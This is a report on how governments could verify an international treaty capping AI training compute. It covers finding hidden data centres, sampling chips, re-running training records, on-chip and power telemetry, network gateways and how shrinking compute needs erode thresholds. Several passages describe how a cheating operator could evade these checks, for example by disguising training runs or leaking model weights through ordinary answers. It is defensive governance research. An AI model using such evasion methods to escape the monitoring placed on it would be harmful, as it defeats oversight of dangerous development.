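| Satellite images | Nobody | Construction, cooling equipment, substations; with heat sensors, whether a site is running | Factories, hospitals, cryptocurrency mines |
| Aircraft and drones | Whoever controls the airspace | The same in finer detail | The same |
| Power records | The electricity company | A large load that hardly varies | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, cold stores |
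| Customs and bank records | Exporting countries and banks | Purchases of chips and equipment | Stock for permitted sites |
| Human sources | At least one person who knows | What the building is for | None, but a report may be mistaken or invented |

### What satellites can show

Once analysts know where a data centre is, they can use satellite images to estimate its power. Epoch AI does this from the number, type and size of the site's cooling units. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, within 1% of the figure in a permit. Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

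Images can also expose a false statement. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found from images of the site that the foundations were still unfinished earlier that month and that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

Finding an unknown site is much harder. Epoch AI found a group of Amazon data centres in Mississippi by searching images of Madison County, but only after news reports had named the county. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large sites without such a lead, because the buildings may look too generic.

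Cost is another obstacle. The Federation puts commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, photographing all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost about $144 million. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images, but each pixel is ten metres across, which is enough to show cleared land but not cooling fans. An agency could use the free images to spot new construction and buy sharper ones only for the most likely sites, but it would miss chips moved into existing buildings.

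Heat sensors can show whether a site is running, which ordinary images can't. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite that can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres across. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* describes a picture from an earlier SatVu satellite in which a site in Rockdale, Texas, stands out because of its heat. That site was a cryptocurrency mine, so heat images could easily raise false alarms in a search for AI data centres.

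Open research is quickly getting better at finding data centres. Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (with a possible range of 30% to 79%), up from the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Most of the sites in the catalogue are in the United States, where companies file permits and announce their plans. The catalogue therefore shows how well researchers can find data centres whose owners aren't hiding them.

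### Power records and human sources

A data centre's electricity use hardly changes between day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Wasil and colleagues suggest roughly estimating a site's computing from its power use, but they expect this to reveal only large violations.

Many businesses other than AI sites draw constant power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts. A 10-megawatt AI site would not stand out among them.

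A government that controls the electricity company could withhold or falsify its power records, so they are of little use for checking that government. They are more useful to a government checking its own companies than to one checking a rival. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the records.

People can reveal what a building is used for, which photographs and electricity bills cannot show. But a determined government could stop staff from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors interview employees regularly and in person. Inspectors can do this at declared sites, where staff may have heard about an undeclared one. Smaller sites offer fewer human sources because they need fewer staff and attract less attention.

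Koopmanschap and Barten also consider intercepting network traffic and measuring vibrations from cooling equipment. They expect intercepts to reveal little, because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the building. Vibration sensors could help confirm an underground site, but someone would have to place them nearby, so inspectors would already need to suspect the location.

### How small a site inspectors can find

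Koopmanschap and Barten analysed how well these methods work at four sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | If the owner isn't hiding it | If the owner is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Inspectors can't rule it out |
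| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial buildings | Harder still |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive outward sign; fits in a 12-metre container | The same |

The sharp change below 10,000 H100s comes from the cooling equipment. Cooling towers are rarely economic below 5 to 10 megawatts. Above that, the towers look out of place, because 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a supermarket.

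Satellites can detect a site's cooling equipment but not the computing done there. As chips become more efficient, the same amount of computing needs less power and cooling, so a 10-megawatt site with newer chips can do more computing than 10,000 H100s.

The importance of these detection limits depends on the treaty's compute threshold. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest threshold anyone has proposed for a ban, but only a month to reach 10^25. A site with 1,000 H100s could reach 10^25 in about 290 days, and one with 100 could reach 10^24, the lowest proposed threshold, in the same time. Satellite searches could therefore greatly help to support a ban at 10^27, but at 10^25 a patient violator could use a site too small to stand out.

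### The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit

The claim that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts rests largely on one test, of Joshua Clymer's 2025 image program. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in the test but missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A program that finds half of all such sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. The program also missed no sites in the sample between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the cut-off could be lower than 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test doesn't establish the smallest size anyone could detect.

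The result for large sites is also limited, because recognising a data centre in a selected image is easier than searching a whole country. A high detection rate alone also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the program would mistake for data centres. The Federation of American Scientists considers automated searches still mostly conceptual.

A search would also have to sort through many legal data centres. In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres are above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the number above 1 megawatt must lie between about 1,325 and 30,000, which is too wide a range for planning inspections.

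These counts are rough. To estimate the number of sites above 100 megawatts, Pilz and Heim started with what large American companies had reported, assumed China had half as many, and arrived at about 100. As a check, they worked out from the industry's total electricity use that there were probably fewer than 225. Companies have built many more since then.

### Sites that someone is hiding

A government that breaks a treaty will try to hide its site, and there is hardly any public evidence on how well that would work. Wasil and colleagues list general ways to defeat each detection method, such as building underground, disguising power use, buying through shell companies and employing fewer people. Each has drawbacks. Building underground, for example, requires visible digging, and the site must still release its heat.

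Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if their operators actively conceal them. The largest of these could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days, so a hidden site could break even the loosest proposed ban. They don't estimate the probability that such a site would escape detection, and they concede that this part of their analysis is very uncertain. The number of chips that nobody can trace, perhaps a million, limits the size of a hidden cluster, but that limit is too high to be very reassuring. Scher and Thiergart would both track chips and search for buildings, but they would rely more on tracking chips, partly because secret data centres may be hard to detect.

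A declared data centre could also contain an undeclared cluster, since its power lines and cooling towers would arouse no suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a building against its design, so that inspectors would notice a hidden room.

### Why most alarms would be false

False alarms become a bigger problem if violations are rarer, and the test less specific, than in the earlier example of ten hidden clusters. As an illustration, suppose that just one of 10,000 sites is illicit, and that a test catches 95% of illicit sites and wrongly flags 5% of legal ones. It would flag about 500 legal sites. The chance that any one flagged site is the illicit one is:

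0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 500) ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

No government could accuse another on those odds, but the test is still useful because it narrows the search from 10,000 sites to about 500, which probably include the right one.

Inspectors can then apply a second test to the flagged sites only. If it is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, the odds improve quickly:

| Tests a site must fail | Chance of catching the illicit site | Legal sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is illicit |
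|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 500 | 0.2% |
| Two | 90% | 25 | 3.5% |
| Three | 86% | About 1 | 41% |

The cost is a greater chance of missing the illicit site, because it has to fail every test.

Real sources are rarely so independent. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent because a site that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. This is a good reason to use both to look for hidden sites, but using both is less helpful for ruling out false alarms, since a cryptocurrency mine also has large cooling equipment and a constant load. Inspectors would learn more by comparing an image with a different kind of evidence, such as customs records or an employee's account.

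### Challenge inspections

Inspecting a site in person is the best way to settle any remaining suspicion about it. Inspectors could see at once whether a building holds AI chips or cryptocurrency mining machines, and check any AI chips against the register. Wasil and colleagues suggest short-notice challenge inspections, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Inspectors could visit only a few sites, so they would need good evidence before each visit. New START, the now-expired nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. At that rate, visiting the 500 sites flagged by one test would take almost 28 years, and the 25 sites flagged by two tests would take about 17 months. Hidden chips could finish a training run in either period, so inspectors would want to start with the largest sites and those with the strongest evidence.

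Governments also have to be willing to use their right to inspect, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention left theirs unused for decades. An AI agreement might avoid this by allowing each side a yearly quota of visits that need no accusation, as New START did for declared bases. A government could still refuse entry to a military site. Refusing would add to suspicion but wouldn't prove a violation, because governments also have legitimate secrets.

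### What intelligence agencies could add

Nearly all the public evidence on detection comes from researchers using commercial images and published documents. Intelligence agencies can also recruit agents, intercept messages and combine private records from many countries. Koopmanschap and Barten think agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research can, but note that the difference is hard to estimate from public information. Agencies can fail, however, as they did when they missed the full extent of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war.

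An agency that finds a site may be unwilling to explain how, which makes it harder to convince other governments. Commercial satellite images can help, because anyone can examine them. If an agent reported a secret data centre, the agency could search commercial archives for pictures of the building's construction and show them to other governments without revealing the agent. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) note that nuclear inspectors already use satellite images together with other data to plan visits and detect changes at facilities.

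## Checking what declared chips are used for

Inspectors who have counted a country's AI chips still need to know what those chips are doing. A permitted training run and a forbidden one can use the same chips and differ only in their code, data and duration. Inspectors could tell the two apart if they could read everything on the chips, but they would also see model weights, customers' messages and perhaps military plans, which few governments would allow. Inspectors therefore need methods that show whether the work stays within the limit and reveal almost nothing else about it.

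### Shavit's scheme, step by step

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described a way to check how declared chips are used in large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) He assumes the operator would like to cheat, but only if it can still appear compliant.

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It also records a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the copy but doesn't reveal what is in it.
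2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, with its settings, its data in order, and full copies of the weights at intervals. Inspectors receive only hashes of this record, which stop the developer from changing it later.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register. They check each chip's serial number, collect its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each snapshot, the developer has to produce the training record that led to it. A snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on the data and settings, so an invented record is very unlikely to match by chance.
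5. Inspectors pick segments of the record and run them again. They start from one saved copy of the weights, repeat the training steps and compare the result with the next copy.
6. If the segments match, software checks the record against the agreed limit, for example by adding up the compute.

The last two steps take place on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. The developer's data never leaves it, and inspectors learn only whether the record passed. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the scheme repeats only a sample of it.

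### How many checks are enough

Inspectors can sample segments in the same way as they sample registered chips. If a fraction f of the segments is false and they check n at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of segments are false, 300 checks again give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed depends on the share of segments that are false, not on the total number of segments, so rarer falsehoods take more checks. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one.

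A forbidden run has to be fairly large, which makes it easier for inspectors to find. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes up about 32% of the chip-hours available in 90 days. If the operator reported those hours as other work, almost a third of its records would be false, and eight checks would be enough to give inspectors a 95% chance of finding a false record. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take up about 3% of the hours, and inspectors would need about 90 checks for the same chance.

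These figures assume that the operator fixed its records before inspectors chose which segments to check, could not predict their choice, and cannot make a false segment pass a re-run. If re-runs exposed only half of the false segments they tested, inspectors would need roughly twice as many checks.

Shavit uses a longer formula to estimate how many chips inspectors would have to examine in a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100 and taking a snapshot about once every ten days. A training run of 10^25 FLOP completed in a month would need about 1,300 of these chips, or one in 7,800. To have a 90% chance of catching it, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

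The world's present stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents has about two thirds of the total speed he assumed, so his estimate is still useful. But the number of inspections rises as the limit falls, and at 10^24 FLOP the same calculation gives about 2,300 inspectors. The guarantee also applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit doesn't prove a violation. Inspectors could correct for this by setting their own target at half the limit.

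### What re-running can't yet establish

Shavit presents the scheme as a set of problems for others to solve, and the hardest is the comparison in step five. When chips repeat the same training steps, small rounding differences build up, so inspectors have to accept results that are close but not identical, which leaves some room for false records. Researchers fooled an early version of this test, which was designed to settle who owns a model, and nobody has proved a version secure against a government willing to spend heavily on cheating. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that an operator can't know which tests a false record would have to pass.

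The scheme also needs chips whose firmware takes the snapshots, and many existing chips lack the necessary security features. Each full copy of the weights may take terabytes of storage.

AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, which have no weights to record. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network, so he would exempt some chips from the snapshots at first. An operator could then use the exempt chips for anything. Later researchers have had some success with this problem.

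### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, place re-running within a larger system. They divide the inspectors' task into four claims to check:

- The declared models and outputs came about as the operator says.
- Those models, their data and their code have the properties that the rules require.
- Known data centres did no undeclared work.
- Nobody has a large hidden stock of chips.

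They then describe six layers, each of which would gather evidence on all four claims.

| Layer | What it examines | Who must trust what | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, model and data on each chip | Inspectors trust the chip's designer and factory | Replacing chips without the features | Some features in use; not secure enough for a treaty |
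| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Both sides trust the taps and the computers that analyse the data | Fitting taps, perhaps redesigning nearby hardware | Designs |
| Sensors outside the chip | Power use and similar measurements | Both sides trust the sensors and the cluster that re-runs the work | Making and installing sensors, building the cluster | Small tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | Staff trust the promised protection | Protection and rewards | Could start soon |
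| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Inspectors trust that staff can speak freely | Interviewers' time and intrusion on staff | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Anything an agency can discover | Other governments trust the agency's report | Agencies' existing work | In use |

Each layer can detect violations that another misses because the layers fail for different reasons. A flaw in a chip's security doesn't affect a power sensor outside the chip, and an engineer who knows of a forbidden run can report it whatever the sensors recorded. The two layers of taps and sensors are less independent of each other, because both would probably send their recordings to the same trusted cluster for analysis. Anyone who compromised that cluster could weaken both.

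A cheater would also pick the easiest of the four claims to fake, which may be the one about hidden chips. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that cheaters could still get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### Functions on the chip

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or attached to a chip that reports or restricts the chip's use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms for governing chips and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

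The cheapest approach would use counters already built into H100s, which record operations, memory accesses and power. Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and software under the operator's control can access them. Ansari therefore considers them suitable for checking companies that cooperate, but weak against a government that wants to cheat.

A stronger design would license each chip for a set amount of computation, after which the chip would stop until someone renewed its licence. Thousands of small circuits spread over the chip would enforce this. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had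 them.

Another proposal, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), puts a separate secure processor next to the AI chip. This processor could save snapshots, compare the chip's memory with the declared work or control which other chips it may connect to. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Adding it to existing chips is important because a function built only into new chips would not cover the millions already running.

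Some Nvidia chips can also run code in a protected area that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. If both governments approved a program in advance, the chip could show that it was running only that program. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect this area from a well-funded government.

Like location checks, all these functions require the operator to trust that they do nothing else. Foreign inspectors would also have to trust that the chip's designer had left no secret way to switch the functions off. Ansari argues that the chips don't need to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find. Nuclear seals work the same way. Any scheme that relies on the chips must then include random physical inspections to look for those marks.

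### Telling training from other work

Adjusting the weights during training takes extra computation, which leaves a pattern in the chip's power and memory use. In 2026, two research teams tested whether software could recognise this pattern without seeing any code or data.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded, once a second, nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and measured the current 10 million times a second. Both teams also tried disguising training as other work to test whether their software could still detect it.

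| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the readings | The chip itself | A probe outside the chip |
| Amount of data | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | 930 five-second recordings, plus 680 of disguised training |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips together | One H200 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2%, with 3.1% false alarms | 97% on undisguised work |
| Detection of the hardest disguises when new to the software | 43–87% | 48–88% |
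| Main condition | Nobody can falsify the readings | Inspectors have access to the hardware |

Gargiulo and Kulp's test gave encouraging results. Disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. At 69%, a run would take more than three times as long or need more than three times as many chips. Their software detected three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had not seen them before. An extra rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%, but the researchers wrote that rule with this disguise in mind, so it may work less well against a new one.

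With a false alarm rate of 3%, a chip doing only permitted work would set off about 88 alarms a day if inspectors judged every 30-second reading separately. Inspectors could ignore brief alarms and look for chips that set off alarms for hours, but some permitted work may resemble training all day.

Neither team tested a system close to the size of a real data centre. Rahman and Tajdari found training on several chips easier to recognise than training on one, with detection of at least 99.6%, which suggests that larger runs may be easier still. They also found that software trained on some chip models worked on others that were not in its training data. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip and models of at most 21 billion parameters, so nobody knows how well their probe would work on other hardware.

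A detector doesn't have to be perfect if inspectors use compute accounting, since they then only need to rule out enough of a site's chip-hours that the rest would be too few for a prohibited training run. A detector might do that by itself if the operator mostly runs models for customers. If the operator mostly trains permitted models, the detector will correctly report training, but inspectors will still have to find out how large each run was.

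Inspectors could also measure how busy a chip is by timing it on a test calculation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes large calculations that occupy the whole chip and take a predictable time. A late answer would suggest that the chip was busy with something else. It would be hard to get the answer from a weaker or distant computer in time, but the test interrupts the chip's normal work.

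### Recording and limiting network traffic

A forbidden model is of little use if it can't leave the data centre where it was made. Cankaya and colleagues propose routing all traffic between the site and the outside world through a gateway that records a hash of everything. Inspectors wouldn't see the contents as they passed through, but could later demand the original data behind any hash and have it checked in a trusted facility. The operator couldn't hand over different data, because it wouldn't match the recorded hash.

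The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Optical splitters copy the light in the cables, so the operator can see that inspectors receive only hashes, and inspectors can see that the operator hasn't altered them. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side contributes half of the process that generates them. A demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but nobody has built one. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion.

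A model's ordinary-looking answers could still carry hidden information out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested a separate server that recomputes a model's answers and flags those the model was unlikely to give. On one of four open-weight models, this cut the rate at which data could be stolen to less than 0.5% of the original, with a false alarm rate of 0.01%. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a site with modest traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

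The same leak is much more serious at a larger site. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips processing customer queries at full capacity could leak a terabyte in less than three days, even with such checks. Their gateway also doesn't stop forbidden work inside the site, and it offers no protection if the site has another connection that inspectors haven't found.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic as well as recording it. Inspectors could divide a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips that exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow connection to everything else. Text needs very little capacity. If each chip writes 2,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token, the group sends out:

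128 × 2,000 × 4 ≈ 1 million bytes per second

Chips that train a model together have to exchange their adjustments to the weights. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one full set of adjustments at two bytes per weight is 810 billion bytes, which would take about nine days to send at that speed. A normal training run needs many thousands of these exchanges.

This method needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors don't have to see any code. They do need access to the site to confirm that nobody has added a cable. The method also works only if a single group of chips is too small to break the limit. A group of 128 H100s would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP but only seven and a half months to reach 10^24. Training techniques that exchange less data would weaken the method further.

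### Checking that an approved model is running

An agreement might allow a data centre to run only certain approved models. Inspectors could then take a sample of questions and answers, run the approved model on the same questions and compare the answers. As with training, rounding differences have made exact comparison difficult.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of these differences come from the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip handles at once, not from chance. If the operator records these details, a second computer can reproduce the result down to the last bit, and the check becomes pass or fail. A different model, or the same model on undeclared software, would usually produce different bits.

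The second computer doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted the results of four Nvidia chip types. Most of his tests covered parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, but one covered the whole model. Some compressed models still gave different results from run to run because of how their software added numbers. The method covers only inference, so it doesn't yet remove the uncertainty in re-running training.

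An exact match shows that the approved model produced a particular answer, but not that the chip did nothing else that day. To rule out other work, inspectors would also need measurements of how busy the chip was.

### Why full cryptographic proof is impractical

Zero-knowledge proofs could, in principle, replace much of this equipment. They let an operator prove that it ran a stated computation correctly without revealing the model or the data. Inspectors wouldn't need to trust the operator's chips, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that checking a proof takes between milliseconds and seconds.

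Producing the proof takes the most computing time, because the operator has to encode each step of the computation as equations and prove that they all hold. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the time at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters.

As a rough illustration, suppose that a query of 1,000 tokens to a model with one billion parameters takes 200 seconds to prove. Answering the query takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP, or five milliseconds on an H100 at 40% utilisation, so the proof takes 40,000 times as long as the answer. If the same ratio held for training, proving a 90-day run would occupy the same chips for almost 10,000 years. Even if proving became a thousand times faster, it would still take about ten years.

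Researchers have produced proofs for single steps of fine-tuning as well as for inference, and special chips might produce such proofs faster. But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reviewed 20 designs for these chips and found that only three had been tested on any AI model, in each case a type of network mainly used for images.

Anchuri and colleagues offer a method that resembles Shavit's sampling. The operator commits to a record of the model's internal calculations and then reveals a few randomly chosen entries. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but it is less certain than a full proof because it relies on different models usually leaving different internal records.

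### A data centre that both sides trust

Re-running training, analysing network recordings and testing a secret model all require a computer that neither side can use to cheat or spy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre for this purpose that the participating governments would verify together. Operators would fit specialised verification hardware in their own data centres, and the shared centre would analyse sensitive evidence without revealing it to anyone.

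Harack and colleagues judge that governments can't verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train across many small sites and that the rules would also cover military and intelligence work. Their judgement is still a forecast about equipment nobody has built, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order".

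The shared centre could be fairly small. To re-run 1% of all the work done on the world's AI chips, inspectors would need about 202,000 H100-equivalents, costing roughly $6 billion at the earlier assumed price of $30,000 each. A much smaller centre might be enough, because the number of checks depends on the share of false records, not on the total amount of work. It would be harder to establish trust. Each government would have to satisfy itself that the other had not tampered with the chips, the software or the building, and keep watching all three afterwards.

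### Inspectors, cameras and switching chips off

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technical tools that aren't ready yet, and that inspectors could begin visiting sites, counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Cameras can't show what a chip is calculating, so their main use is to protect the other checks by showing that nobody has moved a server, opened an enclosure or added a cable. A power probe or a network gateway is of little use if the operator can disconnect it unseen.

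If inspectors can't establish what some chips are doing, they can ask the operator to switch them off. A chip without power can't train anything, and inspectors can confirm that it has none without seeing any code or data. They could watch staff disconnect the servers, seal the cabinets, and leave cameras and electricity meters behind. The meters would have to cover generators and batteries as well as the grid. A site with 10,000 H100s normally draws about 10 megawatts, so a reading below 0.1 megawatts would mean that at most about 100 of them could be running.

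Switching chips off needs no new technology and very little trust, but it is expensive. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $300 million. If they stay useful for five years, each idle year wastes $60 million, before counting lost sales. On the same assumptions, switching off all the world's AI chips for a year would waste about $120 billion, and it would also stop every permitted use. Governments are therefore more likely to accept a shutdown for part of a site or for the length of a dispute.

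A partial shutdown can be enough. If the operator of the 10,000 chips kept 500 running, those 500 would need about 19 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, unless the operator shared the work with chips elsewhere. But the operator could switch the rest back on. Cameras and broken seals would reveal this quickly, and the full site would then need about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP, so other governments would have at most that long to respond.

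## Falling compute requirements and training across many sites

A training limit of 10^25 FLOP could fail to block the models it was meant to prevent, even if inspectors could prove that no run had exceeded it. Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it. They are also learning to train one model on chips at several sites, so a large run no longer needs one large building.

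### Why a fixed threshold lets in better models

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured it for image recognition by calculating how much compute later programs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, the usual yardstick for hardware progress, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

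If a threshold stays fixed while requirements fall, developers can train better and better models without exceeding it. To keep out the same capability, governments have to lower the threshold as fast as the requirement falls. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a threshold that starts at T has to be, after t years:

T ÷ g^t

With a threefold fall each year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to come down to about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years.

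Laws that only require reports or tests face pressure to raise their compute thresholds rather than lower them. As companies use more compute, more of their models pass 10^25 FLOP, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. A regulator who wants to examine only the most advanced models should raise the threshold over time, while governments that want to prevent a particular ability have to lower it.

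### How fast the requirement is falling

The most widely cited estimate for language models is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's errors to its number of parameters and amount of training data. It then added the year to the equation, assuming that better methods make each parameter and each token of training data more effective. In the paper's preferred version, the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a fall of about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main training run, not the later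 training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a later study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used a broader measure of ability and found a faster fall. It combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. To estimate how much extra compute raises the score, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the same Llama family, which share their methods and data. They attributed the improvement that compute couldn't explain to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given score falls sixfold each year, but the range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold one. The range is so wide because the estimates differ between families, from fourfold for Llama 2 to twentyfold for Llama 3.1, and the researchers could not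 explain the difference.

The highest estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the draft treaty discussed earlier. The analysis fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least training compute, and it includes post-training. It also measures something slightly different, the compute a developer needs to reproduce an ability that leading models already have. A government that secretly broke a treaty might be reproducing abilities in this way.

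Readers of the analysis objected that it probably overstates the fall in compute requirements. Later developers can tune their models to well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data. Newer models also often use more compute for each answer, which the training total doesn't include.

Other estimates fall near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists an estimate of about threefold a year, which researchers derived from the falling prices of open models, and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that almost all the evidence points to compute requirements falling severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more. It adds that relaxing some doubtful statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

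These numbers measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. The threefold estimate is based on the most data but leaves out post-training, which has since become more important. MIRI's range best fits the case of a violator, but it has the shortest record and the most obvious sources of bias. Governments would have to set a threshold without knowing whether it will last one year or several.

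Limits on AI development may also need to cover more than algorithms. Epoch AI suggests that better training data may account for most of the fall in compute requirements. If so, a ban on algorithmic research would not address the main cause.

### When a small cluster is enough

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster can perform in one year (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds):

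16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today needs about 50 times as much. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the gap closes after:

ln 50 ÷ ln g years

The table gives the result for each estimate, and also for a single H100, which would have to close a gap of about 800.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Source of the estimate | Years until 16 H100s are enough | Years until one H100 is enough |
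|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The training run would then take another year. A capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would stay out of reach longer, for about 7.8 years if compute requirements fall threefold a year and 4.8 years if they fall sixfold. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett writes that compute-based controls would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

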